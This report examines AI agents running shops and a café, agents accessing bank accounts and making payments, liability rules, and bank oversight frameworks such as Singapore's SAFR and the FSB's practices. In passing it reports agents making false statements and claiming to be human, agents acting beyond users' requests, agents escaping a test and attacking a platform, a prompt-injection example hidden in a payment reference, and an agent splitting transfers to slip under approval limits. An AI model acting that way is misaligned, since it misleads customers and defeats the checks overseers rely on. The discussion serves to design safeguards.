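Early on, the shop had lost about $13,000, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's report. The agent estimated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. That would bring in $15,000 a month, half of which would go on rent. One clerk working eight hours a day at $23 an hour would cost about another $5,500. The remaining $2,000 would have to pay for the stock, the AI and everything else, so $500 a day would almost certainly be too little.

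By September, an AI-run store in San Francisco had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. The news site SFGATE reported these figures after visiting the store, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes its report. The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon.

The $40,000 fall in the balance is a poor measure of the shop's losses. Five months' rent ($37,500) and the one clerk's wages (about $28,000) already total about $25,000 more than that. Either sales covered the difference or Andon paid some of the bills from other funds, and the balance alone doesn't show which.

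The shop would probably have struggled under a human manager too. Many new boutiques lose money in their first months, and the shop's lead employee told Axios that the staff were not pushing sales (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). To measure the agent's contribution, Andon would need to compare the shop with a similar one that had the same budget and a human manager.

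### Eggs for a café without a stove

Andon also rented a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge of it. Mona negotiated with suppliers, hired staff and managed purchasing, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Some of the agent's orders were worse than that headline suggests.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes an AI agent's purchases for a café. In the first week, the agent bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed its oddest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

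The baristas worked in the kitchen and could have stopped both orders in seconds, but they found out only when the food arrived. Asking them first would cost little. If a small shop or café places ten orders a day and an employee paid $23 an hour spends a minute checking each one, the checks cost less than $4 a day. A supermarket with 20,000 products cannot have staff check every order this way.

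### The work people kept

Calling these shops "run by AI" leaves out a lot of human work. Some of it was physical, such as stocking shelves, and much of the rest was legal or supervisory.

| Trial | What people arranged | What people did while it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | The premises, the equipment and the agent's tools | Restocked the fridge, acted as wholesalers and pointed out errors |
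| Project Vend, phase two | The same, plus new procedures and the AI manager | Checked purchases, delivered goods, stopped an illegal contract and restored the manager |
| Wall Street Journal machine | The cabinet, the software and a security camera | Received and recorded stock, returned the PlayStation and ended the trial |
| Andon Market | The lease, the permits and legal employment of the staff | Served customers, approved some decisions, corrected the rota and carried out the dismissal |
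| Stockholm café | The lease | Prepared food, served customers and explained which orders were unusable |

The most important protection for the San Francisco staff was probably that Andon, not the agent, legally employs them. Andon guarantees their pay, so if the agent cancels a shift, people at Andon settle the wages. Staff can also hold Andon to a contract or take it to court, which they couldn't do with a language model.

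The clerks also protected the shop by ignoring the agent. One of them, Felix, told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes disregarded an instruction to check the back room to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. The agent also kept asking him to pick up a loose "coaster" that was an electrical cover built into the floor. He called the agent a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but described his job as almost running the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist.

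### Which check would have caught each mistake

A spending cap, often the first safeguard people suggest for an AI agent, would have prevented only a few of these failures. Most of the bad orders were cheap, and many of the other mistakes involved no spending.

| Check | Mistakes it could have caught | Why it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The PlayStation | It cost far more than the snacks the machine was meant to sell |
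| Minimum price | Cubes sold at a loss, prices cut to zero | The checkout would refuse the sale whatever the agent believed |
| Stock count | Repeated candle orders | The shop already had plenty |
| Prior approval | Eggs, canned tomatoes, toilet-seat covers, the onion contract, the replacement employee | Someone with local or legal knowledge would see the problem |
| Automatic alert | Three days without staff, repeated lateness | A program can compare the rota with opening hours and count late arrivals |
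| No practical check beforehand | The false claim about tea, the agent's claim to be human | Nobody can approve every sentence before the agent uses it |

If the agent ordered a new scent of candle each time, the stock record for that scent would show zero and the order would look sensible. The formula described earlier, which tops each product up to a target, would not prevent the overstocking either. Someone would have to set a limit on the total number of candles.

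Whether human approval catches a mistake also depends on what the approver knows. An Andon employee in an office might have approved the eggs, because 120 is a normal number for a café, while any barista would have refused them. Only someone who knew an obscure law would have caught the problem with the onion contract, and most shop managers would probably have missed it too.

A shop can reduce false statements by limiting what the agent can make up. In phase one of Project Vend, the agent invented payment details. In phase two, payment links meant it no longer had to write them out. Andon Market could similarly print its prices on labels and require the agent to check the stock record before confirming that a product exists. The agent could still invent a reason for choosing a product, but that matters less to a customer.

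### Why Andon runs shops in public

Backlund told Good Morning America in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) that Andon wants to understand how models behave in situations it expects to become common. Anthropic gave a similar reason for Project Vend. An agent's economic value depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without help, and short tests measure this poorly. The forged minutes and the forgotten handbook support this argument, because both problems arose from long contact with real people.

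Critics doubt that Andon Market is much of an experiment. Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. SFGATE's reporter complained that people still have to "rubber stamp" the agent's decisions and that the trial's design could not yield proper results. The complaint about approval is reasonable, because staff who approve everything protect nobody, while staff who review decisions carefully deserve part of the credit for any success.

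Andon also has a commercial reason to attract attention, because in September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to its agents. That is not necessarily a reason to hide mistakes, since the candles and the dismissal have brought it far more coverage than a quiet, profitable shop would have.

Andon took part in every real shop described here, so the evidence comes from a few sites using one company's tools. Many of the customers were AI researchers, journalists or curious visitors. The models also changed, and the founders intend to keep upgrading them, so it can be hard to know which model made which mistake. For example, Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind the dismissal, while TechFeed names Opus 4.8.

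Petersson nevertheless told Fortune (2026) that AI could run a vending machine business now, something like Walmart in two years and health care in five. The newsroom's machine makes even the first claim doubtful where customers can bargain with the agent. Petersson also said that the agent works well on a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once, and running a Walmart store involves far more than a hundred tasks.

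His advice to large companies is more cautious than his forecast. He suggests that they let an AI run a shadow copy of the business and see where it fails. A retailer could record the agent's orders, prices and rotas for a few months without acting on them, and compare them with the human manager's. This would be a cheap way to find mistakes like the 120 eggs. It would reveal little about how the agent copes with customers who try to trick it, because customers would still be dealing with the human manager.

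## AI agents acting in customers' bank accounts and paying by card

Anthropic and Andon Labs gave their shopkeeping agents budgets the companies could afford to lose, but some bank customers have given agents access to their own savings, often by handing over a password. In October 2026, news outlets reported that large American banks were finding such agents in customers' accounts and blocking them. Card networks and technology companies are building ways for agents to pay with the bank's knowledge. Neither blocking agents nor building these payment methods settles who should bear the loss when an agent does something its user didn't want.

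### What the October reports established

In *Scoop* (22 October 2026), Madison Mills reported for Axios that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and other banks were trying to contain the risks from outside companies' agents. Some banks knew of agents in customers' accounts. The customers had generally shared their usernames and passwords so the agents could log in. This violates the rules of most banks, which require customers to log in themselves, but the agents are not breaking into the accounts.

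Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites two people who said that banks were blocking the agents. Some executives had already said so openly. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors in October that letting in just any outside agent was too risky. Richard Wurster, who runs the broker Charles Schwab, said he received a daily count of blocked agents and that the number was small. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* quotes him as putting the number in the "tens and twenties" each week.

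The more alarming claim, that some agents tried to do things their users had not asked for, comes from unnamed people cited by Axios. Reuters attributed the claim to Axios without confirming it. Later articles that only repeat it would add no evidence. Axios gave few details beyond saying that some agents had contacted bank call centres. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms.

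It is also unclear how a bank would know that an agent had disobeyed a customer. The bank can see a transfer but not the conversation in which the customer asked for it, and how unusual the transfer looks may not show whether the customer wanted it. One executive told Axios that banks struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent at all.

Gulf News notes that neither the Axios nor the Reuters report confirmed that any customer had lost money. That is somewhat reassuring, but banks can count only the agents they detect. An agent that types the right password into an ordinary browser can look much like its user, so a small number of blocked agents might mean that few customers use them or that the bank recognises few of them. A low count can be falsely reassuring, as it was when Starling's sanctions software raised few alerts.

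### Arizona's criminal investigation

On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She did not name the other companies or the Arizona banks her office had contacted. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) reported that there was no public information on what the agents had done inside the banks, and no report of affected customers. Such an investigation does not necessarily lead to charges, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, and none had become public by late November.

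"Infiltration" suggests that agents broke in, which would be far more serious than using a password that a customer had shared. Mayes has published no evidence that agents broke into a bank's systems, though the idea is plausible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI over its safeguards two days before Mayes spoke, alleging that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Several American banks had outages in the week before her announcement, which fed suspicion, but nobody has disclosed that an agent caused one.

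### Passwords, read-only access and permission to pay

An agent that has a customer's password can do almost everything the customer can. An agent that needs only to add up last month's grocery bills could also make a transfer or change the postal address. The bank may ask for a one-time code before it pays someone new, but an agent that can read the customer's messages can often read the code too, which leaves only its instructions to keep it to the task.

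To give an agent read-only access, the customer logs in on the bank's own page and agrees to share certain data. The bank then gives the agent a token, a digital key that works only for that data. The agent never sees the password, and if it requests a transfer, the bank's system refuses. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already have this kind of access, and Axios reported that most banks had allowed it for agents or were moving towards it.

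A third option is a token that allows some payments. It might let an agent pay the electricity company up to €100 a month until December, and the customer could cancel it at any time.

| | Shared password | Read-only access | Limited permission to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | The customer's own login | A token for account data | A token for certain payments |
| What it can do | Almost anything the customer can | See balances and transactions | Pay within set amounts, dates or payees |
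| What stops it going further | Mostly its own instructions | The bank refuses | The bank, digital wallet or card network refuses |
| How the customer ends it | Changes the password | Cancels the token | Cancels the token |

The last two are hard limits only if somebody outside the agent enforces them. Schwab is developing read-only connections through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI systems to other software. IBTimes UK explains that Schwab has to set the permissions that make a connection read-only, because the protocol does not do this by itself. A mistake in those permissions could let an agent do more than read data.

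Read-only access also carries risks. *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), by the American research organisation FinRegLab, warns that agents could misuse financial data or share too much of it. A criminal could also send a customer one cent and put an instruction in the payment reference, hoping that an agent reading the statement would follow it. A read-only agent could not move the customer's money, but it might reveal the balance if it could also send emails.

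The broker Robinhood offers accounts for AI agents that keep the funds separate, set limits and include a kill switch, though the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Because the funds are separate, a customer who puts $500 into such an account and does not let the agent borrow can lose no more than $500, even if the agent misunderstands them.

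### One purchase under Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first published in September 2025, shows how a limited permission to pay can work. It relies on digitally signed records called mandates. The signature lets others check who signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since. Suppose Maria wants her agent to buy a coffee machine.

The shop first has to know which agent it is dealing with. In its early form, AP2 relies on lists of agents that shops and payment companies have agreed to trust. Mastercard's own scheme, Agent Pay, recognises and authenticates agents so that the shop and the banks can see that one is involved, according to Westpac NZ (2026). This alone is useful, because a registered agent identifies itself rather than using Maria's password to pass as her.

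If Maria is present, the agent fills a basket and the shop signs it, which commits the shop to those goods at that price. Maria sees the final basket on her phone and signs it too. This is prior approval, much like an ordinary online purchase, except that the agent has done the searching.

A customer who will be absent when the agent makes a purchase signs an instruction beforehand. It describes what she wants and can set a maximum price and an expiry date. For example, she might ask for a capsule coffee machine for up to €150 by Friday. The agent can then buy a suitable machine on Thursday night while she is asleep. A shop that is unsure whether its product fits the instruction can require her to come back and confirm.

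The agent never needs to see Maria's card number, because a digital wallet holds it. When the agent pays, the card network and her bank also receive a record showing that an agent took part and whether she was present. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask her to confirm it, as with any other card payment.

If Maria later disputes the purchase, the signed records show what she asked for, what the shop offered and what the agent bought. That is much better evidence than a bank has after an agent logs in with a password. The card network's rules and the law, not AP2, still determine who pays.

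A signature also does not prove that the customer read what they signed. In Yan's experiment, people approved many actions they should have refused. A spending limit protects Maria only if the wallet or the bank enforces it.

Instructions that last for weeks are harder to enforce. An agent with permission to spend €150 on a coffee machine should lose that permission once it has bought one, or it might buy another from a different shop the next day. In September 2026, EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, published a draft framework, but not yet a set of rules, for payments in which "intent needs to be managed over time", according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo's Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026).

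Very small payments need a limit on the total as well as on each payment. Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines is meant for agents that buy services from one another through huge numbers of tiny payments, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*. An agent stuck in a loop that bought 50 data lookups a second at 2 cents each would spend $3,600 an hour. A cap of $1 per payment would not stop it, but a cap of $20 a day would stop it after 20 seconds.

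### Live payments by agents

In March 2026, the Spanish bank Santander and Mastercard ran a live test in which an AI agent made a payment. *UCP Ecosystem Tracker*, an online digest of such projects, calls it the first fully regulated payment that an agent completed from end to end. In *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce*, Mastercard also reports a live test with the Dutch bank ING and the payment company Worldline, in which every part of the transaction took place in Europe.

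These tests show that an agent's payment can pass through real banking systems, which matters because many older systems were designed for human users. They provide very little evidence of how often agents buy the wrong thing. If an agent made a mistake in one purchase out of 100, a single test would still go well 99% of the time. A bank would need about 300 purchases in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. It would also need to count unwanted purchases as mistakes, not just failed payments.

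Few people seem to want AI agents to pay for them. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) describes a survey in which half of Americans said they had bought something with the help of AI, but only 24% were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. Marianne Lake, who runs JPMorgan's consumer bank, does not expect customers to delegate purchases to agents yet, according to Banking Dive. Agents are more obviously useful for product research. Kelvin Chen of the Consumer Bankers Association says in American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming* that choosing laptops for his two children would take a week of spreadsheets and web browsing. An agent could save him most of that time and still let him make the purchase himself.

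### A coffee machine within the budget

Suppose Maria has 200 coffee capsules at home but does not mention them in her instruction. The agent buys a well-reviewed machine for €129 that takes a different kind of capsule, so she can't use the ones she has. The purchase still passes every automatic check. The agent is genuine, Maria's signature is valid, the price is below €150, the shop is honest and the machine arrives on Thursday.

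A chargeback would probably fail, because the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. In the EU, Maria can normally return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so the mistake might cost her €8 in postage. If the agent had spent the €129 on concert tickets for the wrong evening, she could lose all of it, because the right to return doesn't cover tickets for an event on a fixed date.

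Asking Maria to confirm the purchase is cheap by comparison. Twenty seconds of her time costs about 8 cents at €15 an hour. If the agent chooses badly once in 20 purchases and she notices half of its bad choices, a confirmation saves an average of 20 cents on the returnable machine and about €3.20 on the tickets. Confirmation by a bank clerk would save much less, because the clerk does not know what is in her kitchen.

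Delay can change whether the agent should check with Maria before buying. Tickets for a popular concert may sell out before she looks at her phone. If waiting for her means a one-in-ten chance of missing tickets that she values at €50 more than their price, the delay costs €5 on average, more than the check saves. The agent would do better to ask its questions when she signs the instruction. Asking "Which capsules do you use?" at that point takes a few seconds and avoids delaying the purchase later.

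Who is to blame could also depend on the wording of the instruction. If Maria had named her capsules and the agent ignored that, the signed record would support a complaint against the company that runs the agent. If she had not named them, the company could reply that the agent did as she asked.

### Who pays in the United States

In November 2026, several American banks told customers that they could be responsible for their AI agents' mistakes. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citibank's new terms treat anything an outside agent does as the customer's own act once the customer has given it access, even if somebody hacks the agent. PNC and Citizens adopted similar terms. Customers take on no extra liability when they use Citibank's own AI tools, which gives them a reason to prefer those tools to a competitor's.

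Ally Bank also warned customers by email that AI services could misunderstand them or take unintended actions, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). The retailer Target now treats purchases by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer. Black Enterprise adds that a bank's warning does not automatically override federal consumer protection law.

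The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its main regulation, Regulation E, govern transfers from a consumer's bank account. According to the definition Aguilar (2024) quotes in *Regulation E*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer receives no benefit. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of noticing the theft normally loses at most $50.

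Customers who hand over access themselves have much weaker protection. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that if a customer gives an agent login details to make payments, the law presumes its transfers are authorised, even those the customer did not intend. The rule was written with people in mind. If a man lends his sister his debit card to withdraw $100 and she takes $500, he bears the whole loss unless he has already told the bank that she may no longer use it. By the same reasoning, a customer whose agent pays $1,000 on a $100 bill would have to recover the other $900 from the recipient.

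The case is harder if a criminal hacks the agent. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised when a criminal has obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. The customer gave the password to the agent, not to the criminal who later took control of it. The customer could therefore argue that the bank owes a refund whatever its terms say, because the Act does not allow a contract to waive the rights it gives consumers. The bank could reply that the customer's agent made the transfer with the customer's password, and that the hacking is a matter between the customer and the AI company.

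Customers are better protected if they tell the bank as soon as they stop trusting an agent. Under Regulation E, later transfers by someone whose access the customer has withdrawn can count as unauthorised. Changing the password as well would stop most of these transfers.

Lawyers disagree about whether banks or customers should worry more. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. The Act partly supports this view, because the bank must prove that the customer authorised a disputed transfer. If the agent used the customer's password, the bank's records may not show whether the customer, the agent or a thief logged in. FinRegLab sees a greater risk that customers will absorb losses, because the results of the usual ways of settling payment disputes may vary with the circumstances. Both could be right, since banks might pay for more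 investigations and customers might still lose many of the disputes.

Credit cards have separate rules. Goodwin explains that a payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed. That would help a customer who received a broken coffee machine, but not one whose agent chose the wrong model.

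Businesses have less protection than consumers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of state laws, governs most of their wire transfers. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) also points to the general law on when one party may act for another. If a company and its bank agree on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it, the company usually bears the loss from a payment that passes it. A company that gives an AI agent its payment login could be liable for a large transfer that no employee wanted.

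### European and British payment rules

Strong customer authentication, the two-part identity check that applies in both the EU and Britain, also links the customer's approval of an online payment to the exact amount and the recipient. If Maria confirms the final basket on her phone, her agent's purchase meets this requirement. But if she signs the instruction on Monday and the agent chooses a shop on Thursday, she has approved neither the final price nor the recipient. The Mills Review identified this difficulty in Britain, finding that payment rules assume a person approves each payment.

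Some exceptions already exist for payments without the customer present. A gym can take a varying monthly fee from a card if the member authenticated the original agreement. The member can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the amount was not fixed beforehand and was higher than they could reasonably have expected. These rules suit a company that charges the same customer repeatedly much better than an agent that compares 20 shops and buys from the cheapest. The refund right would not help Maria, since €129 is less than the maximum she set.

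Britain's variable recurring payments are a closer model. A customer authorises a licensed company to make bank transfers within limits, for example up to £200 each and £500 a month, and can cancel the permission at any time. People mostly use these payments to move money between their own accounts. The bank enforces the limits, so an agent working through the licensed company could not exceed them.

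Banks in Europe and Britain have less freedom than American banks to block outside companies from customers' accounts. They must let licensed payment companies start transfers for customers who agree, and may refuse only for good reasons such as suspected fraud. An AI company could apply for such a licence or work with a company that has one. It would then have to identify itself to the bank, and the customer would normally still authenticate each payment.

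A customer who simply gives an agent their password is in a worse position. Banks must refund most unauthorised payments, but they can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, and a bank might argue that a customer who also shared one-time codes was. But if the bank did not require proper authentication, the customer generally owes nothing for an unauthorised payment unless they committed fraud. European banks therefore have a financial reason to keep requiring authentication.

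Britain also protects many people who were tricked into making a bank transfer themselves. The sending and receiving banks share the cost of a refund of up to £85,000 per claim. Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* argues that agents complicate this. Callsign sells fraud-prevention software, so it gains when banks are alarmed, but the problem is real. A fake shop might deceive an agent while its user is asleep. If the rules cover only people deceived by a criminal, the bank could say that nobody deceived the customer. If they also cover agents, banks would have to pay when software they did not choose is deceived.

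### Security and the banks' deposits

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise money leaving an account. He told CNBC on 14 October that the bank was working with AI companies to arrange this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that the bank will restrict agents until it has settled who is liable for the payments they authorise, and that it wants to avoid cases in which customers can't trace money an agent has moved. That worry is reasonable, since money that passes through several accounts in a few minutes is much harder to recover.

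David Sacks, a technology investor, thinks banks should support agents that act at a customer's request. In a statement quoted by The Blaze (2026), he said that most of the activity in the Axios report seemed to involve shared passwords and was in no way a cyberattack. He cited American Express as an example of a better arrangement because it lets users of Meta's assistant Muse grant, limit and withdraw access. He called read-only access a sensible interim step and said that full access through a customer's password needed caution. He and Moynihan therefore disagree more about whether an agent should eventually be able to pay without asking than about the present.

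If a bank bans agents, customers will still have reasons to use them. Some will keep sharing passwords, and the ban creates an incentive to make agents look more like people. A supported connection with a low limit could be safer than a ban, provided the bank can recognise the agents that use it. If it cannot, a ban at least makes the risk clear to customers.

Banks could also lose deposits to AI agents. Many customers leave savings in accounts that pay almost no interest because moving them is a nuisance, but an agent could move them every week. In Pizzolato's *Do AI agents create disintermediation risk for banks?*, the consultant Daniela Hawkins says that a regional bank could face a material risk if a million customers had agents to manage their savings. If each of them moved $10,000, the bank would lose $10 billion in deposits. Replacing those deposits with funding that cost 3 percentage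 points more would reduce its annual profit by $300 million. A customer who moved $10,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 4% would earn $390 more a year.

Albu reports that banks themselves have told regulators about this possibility. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* places agents in a longer history of banks trying to keep control of customers' data, including through lawsuits and lobbying over data-sharing rules. Card networks have an interest in the opposite outcome because they earn fees when agents pay by card. Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) warns banks that agents, rather than customers, may soon choose the bank.

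A bank can have a commercial motive for banning agents and still have a valid security concern, since the ban serves both. Transfers between a customer's own accounts could help show which matters more to the bank. If an agent moves Maria's savings to an account in her name at another bank, she still owns the money and can usually move it back. Such transfers are among the safest an agent can make, but they reduce her bank's deposits. A bank concerned mainly with her safety should allow them early, with a limit and a check that the other account is hers. If it lets agents buy shoes long before it allows these transfers, it is more likely to be protecting its deposits.

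In September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published shared principles for agents that shop and pay. The banks want customers and shops to have choice and control over how they pay and get paid. According to PYMNTS, they also acknowledge that it is unclear who is liable when something goes wrong, and that disputes do not involve every company with a part in the payment. For example, a customer who complains about a coffee machine that an agent chose might deal with the shop and the bank, but not the agent's company.

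The banks' new terms do not fix this. Bank of America, one of the six, is among the banks that have made customers responsible for their agents, according to TechRadar. Such terms may discourage people from sharing passwords, but they give the AI company no reason to reduce its agent's mistakes, and only that company can correct the agent for all of its users at once. If disputes included the AI company and it had to refund purchases that clearly contradicted a signed instruction, it would have a direct reason to correct those mistakes. Customers would still pay for purchases that resulted from instructions that were too vague.

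## Rules and safeguards for banks' own AI agents

Banks that block their customers' AI agents also run their own. All major American banks use them, in businesses such as wealth management and payments, according to *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. A bank can restrain its own agent more tightly than a customer's, because it also controls the systems the agent works in. It can decide which records the agent sees, cap what it spends and make it wait for an employee's approval. Two non-binding documents from 2026, a white paper from Singapore and a set of recommended practices from the FSB, describe how to do this.

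### Singapore's checkpoint

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper with financial and technology companies, "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime" (SAFR). "Runtime" is when software is doing real work rather than being tested. SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own. Fintech News Singapore gives payments, trading orders, credit approvals, reports to regulators and insurance claims as examples of their tasks.

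Under SAFR, an agent proposes an action and a checkpoint decides whether the action goes ahead. Each proposal comes with a record called the governance envelope, which contains the action, the agent's reason for it and the supporting evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four components that work with this record:

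1. The agent identity component confirms that the proposal comes from an agent in the bank's register. Nothing else happens until it has done so.
2. The controls repository is the bank's rulebook. It holds rules from the bank's own policies, the law, product terms and customers' instructions.
3. The disposition engine compares the action with the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny it, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring ("observe").
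4. The audit log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome. Nobody can delete an entry without leaving a trace.

Under SAFR, a person has to approve an action only if the outcome is "escalate". Each bank writes the rules and sets the risk thresholds that lead to that outcome, so a bank with very high thresholds could follow SAFR and hardly ever involve a person.

The bank must also decide which actions go through the checkpoint. It might include every payment but leave out edits to supplier records, because edits don't move money. If an agent replaced a supplier's account number with a criminal's, the next ordinary payment meant for that supplier would go to the criminal.

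### One payment within the limits and one outside

Suppose an agent in a bank's treasury department, which manages the bank's own cash, has to keep at least €10 million in the bank's account in Frankfurt. It can top up the account from another one in Paris. The bank's staff have written these rules:

| Proposed transfer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to €5 million, with a total of no more than €8 million that day | Execute automatically |
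| The same, but to an approved account the agent has not used for six months | Observe |
| Above either limit, but no more than €20 million | Escalate to the treasury manager |
| Above €20 million, or to an account that is not on the approved list | Deny |

At 10 a.m. the agent forecasts that the Frankfurt account will end the day at €8 million, so it proposes a transfer of €3 million. The envelope contains the amount, the two accounts, the reason and the forecast. The checkpoint confirms that this is the registered treasury agent, looks up the rules for transfers and checks the proposal against them. The amount and the day's total are both within the limits, so the transfer goes through immediately and is logged.

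At 2 p.m. the agent detects that a customer payment will soon take another €9 million out of the account. It proposes a €9 million transfer to cover the payment. The agent passes the identity check again, but the transfer exceeds the €5 million limit and would bring the day's total to €12 million. The checkpoint holds it and alerts the treasury manager. She sees in the payment system that the customer cancelled the payment an hour ago, and refuses the transfer.

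She caught the mistake because she looked at more than the agent's evidence. If her screen had shown only the envelope, the forecast would have matched the amount, and she would probably have approved the transfer. The three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment had a similar problem. A bank should therefore give its reviewers figures directly from its own records.

The daily total matters too, because an agent that had learned to avoid delays might split the €9 million into three transfers of €3 million, each below the limit for a single transfer. The first would bring the day's total to €6 million and go through, but the second would bring it to €9 million and go to the manager. Without the daily limit, all three would go through.

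The bank also needs a rule for when nobody answers an agent's request for approval. If the manager who must approve a transfer is in a meeting until 5 p.m., the transfer may miss the deadline for same-day payments. Refusing by default would be safer for payments to outsiders. For transfers between the bank's own accounts, asking a second manager after 15 minutes might be better.

### Where the bank installs the checkpoint

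According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can install SAFR in two ways. It can build an agent that produces a governance record before each action, or it can put a gateway between an existing agent and the bank's other systems to intercept the agent's requests.

The gateway seems safer where the agent might misbehave, because it does not rely on the agent to declare its actions. An agent built to produce its own records can give more context, but the bank must still block any action the agent does not declare. Neither design helps if the agent has another route to the payment system, such as an employee's password.

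The agent's stated reason for a payment deserves less trust than the amount or the account number. A bank's software can verify that an account is on an approved list, but the reason is only the agent's description of its own decision. Such descriptions can be false. The agent that ran Andon's San Francisco shop explained why it had chosen a tea that the shop did not sell.

SAFR creates no new legal duties. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate any future guidance. MAS has separately proposed more formal guidelines on AI risk management. Ang and Samynathan (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, report that these set out what MAS would expect of financial firms, including in their use of agents. MAS published the draft in November 2025 and took comments until 31 January 2026.

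### What the FSB changed between June and October

The FSB published 12 "sound practices" for AI in draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. The tenth concerns human oversight. The FSB wrote in the draft that overseers need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and it warned against oversight that is only a formality.

The draft listed six common forms of oversight. Two are prior approval and live monitoring under other names, though its version of live monitoring also includes people who step in only periodically. "Human-in-command" means people decide how much freedom an agent has and set its limits. A kill switch lets people stop an agent or gradually hand its work back to staff. "Contestability" lets customers appeal decisions, such as a loan refusal. "AI-in-the-loop" means software monitors the system and alerts people to problems.

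For agents that move money, the draft suggested that one or two people approve transfers above a certain value. It also suggested keeping agents away from payment systems, so that an employee has to carry out each payment. That would be stricter than SAFR, under which the €3 million transfer went through with nobody involved.

The final version puts more weight on human approval, as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports.

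| Subject | June draft | October final |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent needs approval | At checkpoints, for high-risk actions and steps outside its original scope | When it meets clear triggers that the firm has set according to risk |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight should suit the risk | More intensive human oversight is critical |
| Comparison with staff | Treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" |

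InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the FSB's final version ties oversight to an AI system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The draft contained the same list, so the change is smaller than some headlines suggest. The main addition is a demand that firms write down in advance when an agent must stop and ask for human approval.

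A trigger is clear if a program can check it without relying on the agent's judgement. "Ask about unusual payments" is a poor trigger because the agent has to decide what is unusual. "Ask before paying an account that someone added or changed in the last 30 days" is much better, and it would also catch the altered supplier record. The draft gave a low confidence score as one reason for a person to step in, which can help when an agent is unsure but not when it is confident and wrong.

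The FSB said it had strengthened its advice partly because of comments on the draft. GFMA (2026), which represents financial firms internationally, sent its comments on 21 July, the day before the deadline, and welcomed the FSB's leadership on the subject. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, had already said that the bank planned to deploy in 2026 agents that work alone for hours, but that agents running for longer were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

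### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

In June the FSB suggested that firms with many agents adapt their human resources controls and treat the agents as synthetic employees. In its final report in October, it dropped the idea and warned that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

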